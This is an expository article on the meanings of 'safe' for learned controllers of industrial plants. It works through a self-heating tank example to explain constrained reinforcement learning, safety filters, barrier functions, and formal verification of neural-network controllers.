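# What "safe" means for a learned controller of a physical or industrial system

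## Controllers, hazards and four meanings of safe

A controller is a device or program that reads measurements from a physical process and sets the valves, pumps, heaters or motors that act on it. Engineers call the process the plant, whether it is a chemical reactor, a cooling system or an engine. For most of the history of automatic control, an engineer wrote the rule that turns measurements into settings. In a learned controller, an algorithm fits that rule to data or finds it by trial and error, usually through reinforcement learning, a branch of machine learning in which a program tries actions and receives a numerical score for the results.

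Learned controllers often outperform conventional ones in simulation, but few of them run hazardous plants. *DEPLOY-RL* (Jang, Baek and colleagues, 2026) attributes this to the lack of a principled way to decide whether a given controller is safe to switch on, not to poor performance. Part of the difficulty is that control engineers, computer scientists, plant managers and regulators use the word "safe" in different senses.

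### The feedback loop and the tank

Controllers of this kind work by feedback. A sensor measures the plant, the controller compares the measurement with the setpoint (the value the operators want) and computes an action, the action changes the plant, and the cycle repeats. The plant's state is the set of quantities, such as temperature and concentration, that together with the action determine what happens next. A disturbance is any influence the controller does not choose, such as a warmer feed. *A Survey and Tutorial of Reinforcement Learning Methods in Process Systems Engineering* (Bloor, del Rio Chanona and colleagues, 2025) expresses the next state as a function of the current state, the action and the disturbance.

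A small example makes this concrete. A tank holds a liquid that gives off heat as it reacts. Let x be its temperature in degrees above setpoint. Each minute,

x(next) = 1.1x − u + w

The cooling u lies between 0 and 1.2, the disturbance w lies between −0.5 and 0.5, and x must not exceed 10. The equation is meant for the hot side only, and the example sets no lower limit on x.

The tank is hard to control because a hotter liquid reacts faster and so heats itself further, an effect represented by the factor 1.1. *Control systems*, guidance issued around 2000 by Britain's workplace safety regulator, the Health and Safety Executive (HSE), singles out heat-producing reactions as particularly demanding for this reason. Without cooling or disturbance, a tank one degree above setpoint is about two degrees above it after eight minutes and passes the 10-degree limit in the twenty-fifth minute.

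The most common rule for choosing u is PID control, short for proportional, integral and derivative. The proportional term responds to the present error. With u = 0.3x, a tank at 2 degrees receives 0.6 of cooling and falls to 1.6 if there is no disturbance. If w stays at 0.5, the proportional term alone leaves the tank at 2.5 degrees, where 0.75 of cooling exactly cancels the disturbance and the self-heating. The integral term adds up past errors and raises the cooling until the remaining error is gone, and the derivative term responds to how fast the error is changing. An engineer tunes three numbers and needs no model of the plant.

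Model predictive control (MPC) needs a model. At every step, the controller solves an optimisation problem over a sequence of future actions, applies only the first, and solves the problem again from the next measurement (Brunke, Greeff and colleagues, 2021, *Safe Learning in Robotics*). For the tank, it might search each minute for the ten cooling values that keep x closest to zero over the next ten minutes, under the constraints that u stays between 0 and 1.2 and x stays at or below 10. Whether x stays within its limit in the real tank depends on how well the equation and the assumed disturbances match the tank's actual behaviour and disturbances.

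Reinforcement learning produces a policy, which is a rule that maps each state to an action. A designer chooses a reward, a number that scores each step, and an algorithm adjusts the policy to make the expected return as large as possible. García and Fernández (2015), in *A Comprehensive Survey on Safe Reinforcement Learning*, define the return as the discounted sum

R = r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …

where r is the reward at each step and γ, between 0 and 1, sets how much later rewards count. Most such algorithms start with no knowledge of the task and explore partly at random, which on a real plant could injure someone or wreck equipment. Engineers therefore do most of the training in a simulator or on recorded data. Bloor and colleagues describe a compromise by Petsagkourakis and colleagues, who first trained a policy for a bioprocess on an approximate model and then let it adapt to the true process.

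This translation into reward does not guarantee that the policy will respect the limit of 10. Suppose the designer gives the policy small penalties for temperature error and cooling, and subtracts 100 points for every minute above 10. A policy that breaches the limit for one minute in ten thousand loses an average of 0.01 points a minute. If the breaches reduce its cooling penalty by more than that, it scores better than a policy that never breaches. Limits can be built into the training problem more firmly, but the plain version lets a policy offset breaches with gains elsewhere. Bloor and colleagues add that standard reinforcement learning does not by itself make the system settle exactly at the setpoint or guarantee stability, both of which plant engineers take for granted.

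### Hazards, violations and harm

A tank at 10.3 degrees has broken its limit, but it may not have hurt anyone or damaged anything. Discussions of safe control often confuse breaking a limit with causing harm, so standard definitions are useful. ISO/IEC's *Safety aspects* (2014), a guide from the two main international standards bodies for drafters of standards, defines harm as injury to people or damage to property or the environment. A hazard is a potential source of harm, and a hazardous event is one that can cause harm. The hot, reacting liquid in the tank is a hazard even when the controller works perfectly. A burst vessel is a hazardous event, and an operator's burns are harm.

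A constraint violation occurs when a plant variable crosses a limit that someone has set. A sensible engineer sets a temperature limit well below the point at which the vessel would fail, so most violations do no harm. Harm can also occur without a violation, as when a corroded flange leaks while the temperature is exactly at setpoint. Some constraints have little to do with harm. In the papermaking simulation that Jang and colleagues use, the "safety constraints" keep the paper's weight within 2% of target and its moisture within 1.5%. Violating them spoils paper, which may matter a great deal to the mill, but a perfect record on those two limits is not evidence that a controller prevents injuries such as burns or crushed hands.

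ISO/IEC defines risk as the combination of a harm's probability and its severity. *Definitions and Terminology*, a safety engineer's glossary, instead defines it as the expected value of the harm, an older and more precise definition that goes back to the mathematician De Moivre in 1711. The glossary warns that an average can mislead where rare extreme events matter most. A tank that spoils a £1,000 batch ten times a year and a tank that causes £10 million of damage once in a thousand years both have an expected loss of £10,000 a year, but few plant owners would regard them as equally safe.

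ISO/IEC define safety as "freedom from risk which is not tolerable", where a tolerable risk is one that society accepts in a given context, based on its current values. A safe plant therefore still carries some risk. ISO/IEC recognize that the public understands "safety" as protection from every hazard, and they advise drafters to avoid the word where it adds nothing, for example by writing "protective helmet" instead of "safety helmet".

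### The layers of a plant

Unlike the tank, which has one controller, a working plant has several, arranged in layers by speed, with protective equipment around them. *Machine Learning for Process Control of (Bio)Chemical Processes* (2023) describes three levels of control. The top level uses an economic calculation to set production targets every few hours or days. Supervisory control, usually MPC, calculates how to reach those targets. The regulatory layer, mostly PID loops, moves the valves within seconds and counteracts fast disturbances.

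Companies build these levels mainly to make money. HSE says that designers optimise the normal control system for production and flexible operation, and that accidents often result from its failure. The older HSE guidance doesn't allow anyone to claim a rate below one dangerous failure per 100,000 hours (about eleven years) for an ordinary control system. It treats such a failure as a possible start of an accident, rather than as the loss of a protection against one.

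Alarms come next, and they tell an operator that the plant is leaving its normal range while there is still time to respond. Operators are not very reliable at responding correctly. HSE typically assumes that an operator fails to take the correct action one time in ten, and it accepts no failure rate lower than one in a hundred, even with exceptional care over training and alarm design.

If the operator does not correct the problem, the plant should shut down automatically. A safety instrumented system has its own sensors, logic and valves, separate from normal control, and forces the plant into a safe state when a measurement crosses a set point. HSE calls this action a trip and keeps the word "interlock" for logic that blocks a dangerous command before it takes effect, though many engineers use "interlock" for both. For the tank, a trip might stop the feed and open an emergency cooling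 valve, whatever u the controller had computed. The demand rate is how often normal control lets a measurement cross that set point. HSE asks designers to count these demands because a shutdown system that fails once in a hundred demands protects a plant well if it faces one demand in ten years, but badly if it faces one a week.

Most proposals for industry place the learned controller above or beside the regulatory layer and leave the shutdown system unchanged. *Safety-Gated Agentic Supervisory Control on a Coupled Distillation Benchmark* (Rosenthal, 2026) simulated a distillation column in which a large language model set new purity targets every five minutes. The regulatory layer worked to meet them, and the model did not control the valves directly. The results suggest why this division of labour is attractive. When the column had to move to new targets away from its usual operating point,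 the model's accumulated error was at most 36% of a conventional MPC's in the conditions that suited the model best. When the column had to hold steady against disturbances, the model's error was about ten times the MPC's. These results come from one simulated column and one language model.

A second arrangement keeps the old controller and lets the learned program tune it. Gu (2026), in *Augmenting PID Control with Deep Reinforcement Learning*, used reinforcement learning to find good operating parameters on a simulated industrial benchmark, then gave them to a plain PID controller. *Optimizing Operation Recipes with Reinforcement Learning for Safe and Interpretable Control* (2025) proposes something similar for chemical processes, where a program adjusts the numbers in an expert's operating recipe and its PID loops but cannot alter their structure. Its safety argument is that the result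 should be safe as long as the numbers stay within a range that experts have certified.

A learned controller has the most authority when it controls the actuators directly. Under the older HSE guidance, plant operators should treat any learning system used this way as novel and assess its risks accordingly. In the tank example, the learned controller nonetheless sets the cooling directly, because without a PID loop underneath, all the effects of its actions appear in x.

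### Four meanings

Researchers use "safe" in more than one sense, even within a single field. García and Fernández define safe reinforcement learning by "reasonable system performance", respect for safety constraints, or both, and note that the risk need not be physical. Four meanings recur among the people who build, study, run and regulate plants.

1. The plant stays inside its stated limits. Control engineers and many researchers in safe reinforcement learning use the word this way. For the tank it means that from an acceptable starting temperature, x never exceeds 10, whatever w does within its range.

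2. Somebody has proved it. Researchers in formal verification, the part of computer science that proves properties of programs, call a controller safe when a proof covers every case that a stated model allows. The property may well be the same limit of 10, but simulated runs, however many, do not count as proof.

3. The learned controller does no worse than the controller it replaces. Machine-learning researchers who want to improve on a working system speak this way, under the name of safe policy improvement, and so do plant managers who must approve the change. For the tank the claim might be that x exceeds 10 no more often than it did under the old PID loop.

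4. Independent equipment keeps the remaining risk tolerable. This is the sense of regulators and functional-safety engineers, who specify how reliable protective equipment must be. The learned controller may fail, provided that the shutdown system catches the failures often enough to keep the frequency of a burst tank below a stated number.

Staying inside limits, having a proof and keeping risk tolerable are absolute claims about the plant, made without reference to another controller. Doing no worse than the old controller is a relative claim, so what it implies about the tank depends on how the old controller behaved.

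An absolute safety claim still depends on assumptions. The guarantee about the limit of 10 holds only if w stays between −0.5 and 0.5, and a proof applies only to the model it was written about. The tolerable level of risk is also a choice. Even an absolute number can be chosen partly by comparison, because ISO/IEC allow an assessor to evaluate a risk by comparing the product with similar ones.

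## Safety as staying inside stated limits

Under one definition, a controller is safe if it keeps the plant within stated limits. This definition can use the limits that plant engineers already write down, which cover many of the hazards they worry about. For example, a reactor must stay below a set temperature, a vessel must stay below a set pressure, and the level in a tank must stay high enough that the pump doesn't run dry.

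There is a strong case for this definition. It concerns the plant, which is what can injure people. Anyone with a thermometer and a log can check the claim, and a single reading of 10.3 degrees in the example tank refutes it, however good the controller's average score. The claim doesn't depend on a comparison with another controller, so it means the same on a new plant that has never had one as on an old plant with a badly tuned PID loop. A firm constraint also stops the controller from accepting breaches in exchange for lower cooling costs, which a plain reward allows.

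The strictness of a constraint depends on how the designer formulates it. In a learning problem, the designer can write "the temperature stays at or below 10" as a limit on an average, a limit on the probability of exceeding 10, or a condition that must hold every minute. A controller that satisfies one version may fail another.

### Three strengths of constraint

Most research on constrained reinforcement learning starts from the constrained Markov decision process (CMDP). A Markov decision process is the usual mathematical model of reinforcement learning, in which the chance of reaching each next state depends only on the present state and action. The constrained version adds a second running cost, c, and a budget for it, κ. For the tank, c might be 1 in any minute that ends above 10 degrees and 0 otherwise. The policy π must then minimise its ordinary expected cost subject to

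E[c₀ + γc₁ + γ²c₂ + …] ≤ κ

where E denotes the average over many runs under π, and γ is again the discount factor.

Because the budget applies to an average, a controller can meet it even if its excursions are concentrated in a few batches. Suppose c counts excursions above 10 degrees, there is no discount, and κ is 0.1 excursions per batch. A controller with one excursion in every tenth batch meets the budget, and so does one that runs 99 clean batches and has ten excursions in the hundredth. If the vessel tolerates one excursion in a batch but not ten, the second controller is much more dangerous.

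Discounting makes the problem worse. With a discount factor γ of 0.99 per minute, an excursion five hours into a batch counts for only about 0.05 of one at the start, so a controller could trade one early excursion for about twenty late ones. Nothing about a hot reactor justifies that weighting. Bloor and colleagues point out that the constrained Markov decision process (CMDP) does not prohibit individual violations, and they judge constraints on expectations "typically insufficient for most engineering systems".

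Researchers use the CMDP anyway because ordinary learning algorithms can solve it. A common method gives violations a weight λ and minimises J + λ(J_C − κ), where J is the ordinary expected cost and J_C the expected violation cost. The algorithm raises λ while the policy exceeds its budget κ and lowers it when the policy is under budget, so the designer no longer has to guess a penalty such as 100 points a minute. The method also needs no model of the plant. *Provably Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Krasowski, Thumm and colleagues, 2022) counts this as the main advantage of such soft constraints and recommends them where unsafe actions do no major damage. The policy learns about the limit by breaking it, which is tolerable in a simulator.

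A chance constraint replaces the average with a probability:

P(xₜ ≤ 10) ≥ 1 − δ for every minute t

Here δ is the risk that the designer accepts, and its meaning depends on the period it covers. Suppose δ is 0.001 and a batch lasts 600 minutes. If violations were independent from minute to minute, about 45% of batches would contain at least one. If they all fell in the same batches, one batch in a thousand would spend its whole length above the limit and the rest would have no violations. Both patterns satisfy the formula. A designer can instead require that the whole batch stay below 10 with probability 0.99. The controller with one excursion in every tenth batch fails this requirement, while the one with ten excursions in every hundredth batch passes, because the requirement limits how many batches are bad, regardless of how bad they are.

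To meet a chance constraint, designers usually train against a stricter limit than the real one. The margin between the two limits is called a backoff. Bloor and colleagues describe an algorithm by Petsagkourakis and colleagues that tunes the backoffs together with the policy. For the tank, it might train the policy to stay below 9.4 and adjust that figure until enough simulated batches stay below 10. Mowbray and colleagues base the margin on the uncertainty of a statistical model of the process, so that the policy stays further from the limit where data are sparse.

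The strongest form leaves probability out:

xₜ ≤ 10 for every t and every sequence of disturbances between −0.5 and 0.5

A controller meets this condition only if no permitted sequence of disturbances can push the tank past its limit. Checking this requires a model of the plant and a bound on the disturbance, but sometimes no bound can be justified. Wabersich, Hewing and colleagues (2019), in *Probabilistic model predictive safety certification for learning-based control*, note that engineers often model noise as Gaussian, which puts no limit on its size. Under that model, a disturbance could carry the tank past 10 in a single minute from any starting temperature, so no controller could satisfy the hard constraint. They therefore define safety by chance constraints, which still make sense when the noise is unbounded.

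In their October 2025 survey, Bloor and colleagues sort these demands in two ways. Statistical safety means that the constraints hold in expectation, while hard safety means that they hold at every time step. Training safety covers the period when the policy is still exploring, and deployment safety covers the period after it has settled. They argue that the standard methods mostly provide statistical safety for settled policies, whereas process plants typically need hard safety in both periods. Training safety matters even for a policy that learns in a simulator if that policy later adapts on the real process.

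Krasowski and colleagues use "provably safe" only for methods that offer hard guarantees in both periods. Their literature search found 160 papers that seemed relevant, of which 47 qualified. Those 47 cover drones, cars, robots, power systems, games and a few other applications, including engine emissions, but not the control of chemical reactors.

### The safe set of the tank

Checking the limit one minute at a time is not enough to keep a hard constraint. Take the tank at 8 degrees, comfortably inside its limit. Turn the cooling up to its maximum of 1.2 and let the disturbance sit at its worst value, 0.5. The tank's equation, x(next) = 1.1x − u + w, becomes

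x(next) = 1.1x − 0.7

which is the same as

x(next) − 7 = 1.1(x − 7)

The gap between the tank's temperature and 7 degrees therefore grows by 10% every minute. Starting from 8 degrees, the tank reaches 9.85 after eleven minutes and 10.14 after twelve. No controller could have done better during those twelve minutes, because the cooling was at full power throughout. The failure began before the tank reached 8 degrees, while every reading was within limits.

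At 7 degrees, full cooling exactly balances the self-heating and the worst disturbance, and below 7 it more than offsets them. A tank that starts at or below 7 degrees can therefore be kept in that range indefinitely. These temperatures form the tank's safe set, the states from which permitted actions can keep every constraint satisfied from then on. Control theorists call a set forward invariant under a controller if every path that starts in the set stays in it. A set is robust control invariant if, at every state in it, some permitted action keeps the next state in the set under every possible disturbance. The set x ≤ 7 is robust control invariant, and it is forward invariant under full cooling.

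A tank between 7 and 10 degrees can still stay safe. With no disturbance, full cooling brings it from 8 degrees down to 7.6 in a minute. But whether it stays safe depends on which disturbances occur, so a hard guarantee can't cover those temperatures.

The size of the safe set depends on how much disturbance the designer allows for. If the disturbance w can reach W, then for W between 0.2 and 1.2 the highest safe temperature is 10(1.2 − W). The safe set reaches the limit of 10 at W = 0.2, but ends at 7 when W = 0.5 and at 5 when W = 0.7. An engineer who overstates W to be cautious gives up usable temperature range, but if W is understated, the safety guarantee may not hold. Krasowski and colleagues mention methods that estimate the bound from operating data to recover some of the lost range.

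### Deriving the filter

Once the safe set is known, the rule for staying in it takes one line of algebra. The next temperature must not exceed 7 even under the worst disturbance:

1.1x − u + 0.5 ≤ 7

which rearranges to

u ≥ 1.1x − 6.5

This is the tank's safety filter. Below about 5.9 degrees the right-hand side is negative, so the learned controller can apply any amount of cooling. At 7 degrees the rule requires u to be at least 1.2, which leaves full cooling as the only option.

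Now suppose the tank is at 6.5 degrees and the learned controller proposes u = 0.2. The rule requires at least 0.65. Without the filter, the tank could reach 7.45 degrees a minute later. That breaks no limit, but if the worst disturbance persisted, the tank would pass 10 degrees twenty minutes after that, even with full cooling from then on. The filter raises the cooling to 0.65, which keeps the next temperature to at most 7 degrees.

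The filter does not depend on how the learned controller works, so an engineer who trusts the filter does not have to prove anything about the controller. Wabersich and Zeilinger (2018), in *Linear model predictive safety certification for learning-based control*, build their general definition on this. They call a set of states safe if a backup control law exists such that the following procedure keeps the plant within its constraints forever: apply the learned action if it respects the actuator limits and every allowed disturbance leaves the next state in the set, and otherwise apply the backup. The proposed action could come from a neural network still in training, or even from a person, a case they compare to electronic stability control in a car, which corrects the driver.

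The filter does need a temperature reading. Suppose the thermometer can be off by 0.2 degrees in either direction. To be safe, the filter must treat a reading of 6.5 as 6.7, which raises its minimum cooling from 0.65 to 0.87. Krasowski and colleagues include among the conditions of any such guarantee that observations be correct within known noise bounds. Chemical plants often measure temperature every second but composition only occasionally, so this condition will be harder to meet for some constraints than in this example.

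### Barrier functions and predictive filters

The tank's filter steps in late. It leaves the learned controller alone until the worst case would carry the tank past 7, and then corrects it just enough. A control barrier function gives the designer a way to start earlier and act more gently. It is a function h of the state that is positive inside the safe set, zero on its edge and negative outside, and the control action must satisfy

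dh/dt ≥ −α(h)

where α is an increasing function with α(0) = 0. Deep inside the set, h is large and may fall quickly. As the plant nears the edge the permitted rate of fall shrinks, and at the edge h may not fall at all.

For the tank, take h = 7 − x, the distance to the edge. In a version for one-minute steps, the worst case may use up no more than a fraction k of that distance each minute, with k between 0 and 1. Putting this into the tank's equation gives

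u ≥ (0.1 + k)x + 0.5 − 7k

With k = 1, this is the filter already derived. With k = 0.5, it becomes u ≥ 0.6x − 3, which begins to act at 5 degrees and requires cooling of at least 0.9 at 6.5 degrees. The guarantee is the same, but the tank approaches the edge more slowly because the filter starts restricting the learned controller sooner.

Barrier functions are popular because they simplify the computation. In the large class of plants where the action enters the equations linearly, the condition on u is also linear, however complicated the dependence on the state. Finding the nearest permitted action is then a quadratic program, an optimisation problem that standard software solves efficiently. Finding h is harder. The tank has only one variable, and its safe set can be found with school algebra, but Krasowski and colleagues warn that a barrier function is "not trivial to find" and that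 the effort of constructing one can grow exponentially with the number of state variables.

A predictive safety filter checks proposed actions without writing down the safe set. At each step it searches for a plan that begins with the proposed action, keeps within every constraint, and ends after a fixed number of steps in a smaller region that engineers already know to be safe. If it finds such a plan, it allows the action. If not, it looks for the closest action that does begin such a plan. Suppose the tank's engineers have established only that temperatures up to 4 degrees are safe. A filter that plans ten minutes ahead can certify temperatures up to 5.84, because ten minutes of full cooling bring the tank from there to 4 even in the worst case. One that plans twenty minutes ahead can certify temperatures up to 6.55. As the horizon lengthens, the certified region approaches the true edge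 at 7, but the filter needs more computation each minute.

Wabersich and Zeilinger develop such a filter for plants described by linear equations plus a bounded disturbance, which can also represent moderate errors in the equations. Their filter plans for an idealised plant without disturbances and tightens the limits to leave room for the real plant's deviations. A simple feedback law keeps the real plant within a known distance of the planned path, in what they call a tube. If the search finds no plan, the filter follows the rest of the last plan it found, which still leads into the known safe region, where the backup law takes over. They can therefore prove that the constraints hold forever, even though the search looks only a few steps ahead.

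Wabersich and colleagues argue that a safety filter often needs to look much less far ahead than a good controller does. Checking that a car can still brake to a safe low speed requires only a short prediction, while driving comfortably requires a long one. On this view, the learned controller can plan for the distant future while the filter checks the next few moments. Their probabilistic version replaces the tube guaranteed to contain the real state with one that contains it with a stated probability. They demonstrated it on a simulated car learning to follow a track.

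### Masking, replacement and projection

How a filter responds to a proposed action it flags as unsafe affects both the plant and the learning. Krasowski and colleagues distinguish three responses. They begin with a safety function that marks each state-action pair as verified or not. The function may reject a safe action but must never accept an unsafe one.

Masking removes unverified actions before the policy chooses. If the tank's cooling valve has seven positions, from 0 to 1.2 in steps of 0.2, then at 6.5 degrees the mask rules out the four positions below 0.65 and leaves 0.8, 1.0 and 1.2. The mask then scales up the policy's probabilities for these three positions, for example from 10%, 5% and 5% to 50%, 25% and 25%. This is easy to program for a short list of actions. For a continuous range, Krasowski and colleagues propose scaling the full range of actions to fit inside the verified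 part, but their formula requires both ranges to be boxes with the same centre, and few plants will meet that condition.

Replacement lets the policy propose any action and substitutes a verified one when the proposal fails verification. The substitute may be drawn at random from the verified actions or come from a failsafe controller, which in an industrial setting would often be the trusted controller already on site. At 6.5 degrees, a random draw would fall between 0.65 and 1.2, and a failsafe that always cooled at full power would give 1.2.

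Projection picks the verified action closest to the proposal:

minimise the distance between û and u, subject to û being verified safe in state x

For the tank, projection changes a proposed cooling of 0.2 to 0.65. This alters the learned controller's action as little as possible, but it can leave fewer permitted actions at later steps. If the worst disturbance follows, a cooling of 0.65 puts the tank at exactly 7 degrees, where the filter permits only full cooling. Had the filter substituted full cooling, the tank would have been at 6.45 degrees at worst, where any cooling from about 0.6 upwards is permitted. In experiments by Krasowski and colleagues, projection left the policy with a very small set of permitted actions after a few unsafe proposals in a row.

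### What filters cost, as measured

Those experiments compared the three methods on two simulated tasks, balancing an inverted pendulum and holding a drone steady in a vertical plane. Krasowski and colleagues used the same computed safe set for every method and trained five learning algorithms with ten random seeds each. The unfiltered policies broke the limits during training, even after their performance had levelled off, while the filtered policies never did. However, the simulator drew its disturbances from the same bounded set that the filter assumed, so the filtered policies' result shows that the code implemented the theory correctly but hardly tests the theory's assumptions.

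The effect on performance is more informative because theory does not settle it. On the drone task, replacement with random safe actions earned more reward on average than projection or masking, and it intervened less often. Small numerical errors also left projection's optimisation problem without a solution, and Krasowski and colleagues advise against projection unless a barrier function or predictive controller is already available. Subtracting a penalty from the reward each time the filter intervened gave the best results. Policies trained this way earned more reward than the average unfiltered policy, so the filter did not reduce performance on this task.

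That result probably makes filters in general look better than they are. The drone's job was to stay near one position, and a policy that does this well has little reason to go near its limits. A policy running a reactor that makes more product the hotter it gets does have a reason. If the tank's owners earned more with every degree, the filter would lose them the income from the three degrees between 7 and 10 whenever the worst disturbance didn't occur, which would be most of the time. Krasowski and colleagues warn that a filter with an overly cautious safety function leaves a policy only trivial actions, such as keeping a car parked at the roadside.

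Filters can also make learning harder. In the tank at 6.5 degrees, projection turns every proposal below 0.65 into 0.65. Proposing 0.6 and proposing no cooling therefore lead to the same temperature and the same reward, so a policy can't learn from the reward that the second proposal is further from 0.65. *Safe Reinforcement Learning using Action Projection* (Markgraf, Sawant and colleagues, 2026) calls this action aliasing and studies how it depends on where the designer puts the filter.

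The filter can be treated as part of the plant or as the last layer of the policy. In the first case, the learning algorithm is unchanged, and the filter affects learning only through its consequences. In the second, the algorithm calculates how a small change in the proposed action would alter the filtered action. In the tank example, a small change to a proposal below 0.65 does not alter the filtered action, so the slope is zero and gives no direction for improving the policy.

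Markgraf and colleagues prove that, under mild assumptions, the best achievable performance is the same whether the filter sits inside or outside the policy. In their experiments, aliasing did more damage when the filter was inside. The remedy is a penalty like the one that worked on the drone, except that it grows with the size of the correction. In the tank, a proposal of 0.6 would then receive a small penalty and a proposal of zero one thirteen times as large, which restores the signal lost to aliasing. With a suitable penalty, the filter inside the policy performed as well as or better than the filter outside it across a range of tasks. An industrial team could reasonably start with the filter outside, since that leaves the learning algorithm unchanged.

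Some problems with safety filters appear only after deployment, when a policy trained without a filter has its actions overridden for the first time. *Predictive Safety Shield for Dyna-Q Reinforcement Learning* (Jin, Krasowski and Vanneaux, 2025) describes two of them. A filter that intervenes only at the last moment can make the system oscillate at the edge of the safe set, as the policy pushes outward and the filter pushes back. A robot can also get stuck in front of an obstacle, safe but making no progress, because its policy keeps directing it through the obstacle.

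One method looks several steps ahead. If the policy's plan would become unsafe within that horizon, the program simulates various continuations with the filter on, revises its estimates of which actions are worth taking, and chooses again. In tests on gridworlds, which are small maze-like maps crossed one square at a time, even short horizons could be enough to find the best path. The method also worked without retraining on maps that differed from the one used in training. Unlike a reactor, however, a gridworld has a finite number of states.

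The study closest to a real process plant comes without the guarantee. In *Safe Deployment of Offline Reinforcement Learning via Input Convex Action Correction*, a collaboration between Imperial College London and Shell, Durkin, Stolte and colleagues (2025) simulated a polymerisation reactor that runs at 350 to 355 kelvin and goes into thermal runaway at roughly 365. They trained a policy to imitate recorded runs of conventional controllers, some poorly tuned, then added a correction step that nudges each action towards a lower predicted cost. A neural network predicts this cost, and its structure ensures that for any given state the cost forms a single bowl over the possible actions, so moving downhill always leads towards the lowest point.

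The correction raised the imitating policy's score fourteenfold in a change of product grade that took the reactor from 355 to 350 kelvin. The reactor reached its new polymer concentration much faster, with some overshoot, and stayed within safe operating bounds in every run. The bowl-shaped network predicted costs less accurately than an ordinary one (an average error of 2.20 against 0.47) but gave steadier corrections.

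Durkin and colleagues call their correction a safety layer, but unlike the tank's filter, it moves the action towards lower predicted cost and never checks whether the next state lies in a safe set. Its good record comes only from simulated runs of a transition in which the reactor cools down, while Durkin and colleagues place the real danger of runaway in start-up and in the opposite change of grade. The reactor may well have a better controller, but it has no guarantee of satisfying a hard constraint.

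They had practical reasons to settle for this. Their method learns from historical data and needs no explicit description of the safe set, which may be impractical to obtain for a large plant. Hamilton–Jacobi reachability analysis, the most general technique for computing safe sets, handles almost any shape of set and any bounded disturbance, but Krasowski and colleagues report that it becomes infeasible beyond about four state variables. A distillation column may have hundreds, according to Bloor and colleagues. Other techniques scale better but can represent fewer shapes.

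## Safety as a mathematical proof

Researchers in formal verification call a learned controller safe only if someone has proved that a specified property holds for every state in a specified region. The tank's safety filter does not require such a proof about the controller.

The best argument for proof is that it covers the cases nobody tests. Suppose a learned controller for the tank behaves well everywhere except between 6.93 and 6.94 degrees, where a quirk of training makes it switch the cooling off. An engineer who tests it at a hundred random temperatures between 5 and 7 degrees has a 61% chance of missing the fault. But this controller can't be proved safe, because without cooling the tank can go from 6.94 degrees to 8.13 in a minute, and a proof would have to show that it stays at or below 7. Adding variables makes thorough testing even harder. Trying every combination of a hundred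 values for each of five sensor readings takes ten billion tests and still leaves the gaps between those values untested.

A proof also requires writing down the assumptions. For the tank, these include the largest allowed disturbance, so the owner knows what to check on site. A failed attempt can be useful too, because many tools return a specific state that violates the claim when it is false.

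### Proving the tank safe

Suppose that training has produced this rule for the cooling:

u = min(1.2, max(0, 0.6x − 3))

It leaves the cooling off up to 5 degrees, raises it steadily from there, and reaches full power at 7. It is also a very small neural network. Many networks consist of units that output max(0, z), where z is a weighted sum of the unit's inputs plus a constant. Engineers call such a unit a ReLU, short for rectified linear unit, and two of them reproduce the tank's rule:

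u = max(0, 0.6x − 3) − max(0, 0.6x − 4.2)

To prove that a tank at or below 7 degrees stays there, it is enough to show that a one-minute step from any such temperature ends at or below 7, because the same argument then applies to every later minute.

The simplest method, interval arithmetic, replaces each quantity with its range. If x is between 5 and 7, then 1.1x is at most 7.7, u is at least 0 and w is at most 0.5, so the next temperature is at most 8.2. This bound is correct, but it doesn't prove that the temperature stays at or below 7. It combines the heat of a tank at 7 degrees with the cooling of a tank at 5, although a tank can't be at both temperatures at once.

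The remedy is to keep the link between x and u. Between 5 and 7 degrees u equals 0.6x − 3, so

x(next) = 1.1x − (0.6x − 3) + w ≤ 0.5x + 3.5

which is at most 7 when x is at most 7. Below 5 degrees there is no cooling, and the next temperature is at most 1.1 × 5 + 0.5 = 6. The two cases cover every temperature up to 7, which completes the proof.

Cutting the range into pieces also tightens interval arithmetic. With twenty pieces of 0.1 degrees each, the worst bound falls from 8.2 to 7.06, and eighteen pieces pass. But no matter how thin the pieces are, the one next to 7 fails, because the true worst case there is exactly 7 and interval arithmetic always overestimates it slightly. Verification tools therefore combine the two ideas, using linear bounds to track how the output depends on the input and splitting the problem into cases when those bounds are too loose.

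### Solvers and the collision-avoidance networks

Each ReLU is either on, passing z through, or off, giving zero. The tank's proof needed two cases, but a network with 300 units has up to 2³⁰⁰ combinations of on and off, or about 10⁹⁰. Verifying such networks is NP-complete in general, so no known algorithm solves every instance in reasonable time as networks grow. Practical solvers have to rule out most combinations without examining them.

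They usually do this by searching for a counterexample. For the tank, a counterexample would be a temperature x at or below 7 from which the next temperature can exceed 7. If the first unit is on, this requires x to be above 7, which contradicts the starting condition. If the unit is off, it requires x to be above 5.9, but the unit is off only when x is 5 or below. Both cases are impossible, so no counterexample exists.

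Linear bounds can make even this split unnecessary. Because max(0, z) is never less than z or 0, a solver can replace the unit with either line when it needs a lower bound on the cooling. The line z gives 0.5x + 3.5 for every temperature up to 7, which proves the claim in one step, while the line 0 gives 8.2, which is too loose to prove it. Much of the skill in building a solver is in choosing good lines. α,β-CROWN, the most successful tool of recent years, adjusts their slopes by gradient ascent and splits a unit into its on and off cases only when the bounds are still too loose.

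The best-known test for these solvers uses ACAS Xu, a collision-avoidance system for unmanned aircraft. Researchers trained 45 networks to issue its turn advisories. Each network has 300 ReLUs in six layers, takes five numbers describing the two aircraft, and scores five possible advisories. The 2017 paper on the solver Reluplex listed ten properties for these networks. One is that the network must not advise "clear of conflict" when another aircraft is straight ahead and approaching. Checking one property on one network took between seconds and days, and some runs never finished.

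Solvers have since become much faster. Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026), in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*, report that three tools settled all 186 combinations of network and property within 116 seconds each. The property held in 139 cases, and the tools found a counterexample in the other 47.

The competition has also grown. *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025) reports that eight teams worked on 16 regular benchmarks. The 2026 competition had 24 regular benchmarks containing 3,373 questions. α,β-CROWN settled 3,164 of them, including all 18 about an image classifier with 138 million parameters.

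That last figure is weak evidence about control. The 18 questions were whether limited changes to one particular picture, in some cases to a single pixel, could change the classifier's answer. A controller needs a proof over its whole operating range, and the size of that range matters as much as the size of the network.

A power-grid benchmark is closer to industrial practice. Its networks predict operating settings for a given electrical load, and a solver must prove or disprove that small changes in load never make those settings break limits on generators, lines or voltages by more than a tolerance. The solver α,β-CROWN settled 68 of the 69 properties, proving 62 and disproving 6. But each network computes its settings once for each load, so the proof doesn't have to cover how one decision affects the next.

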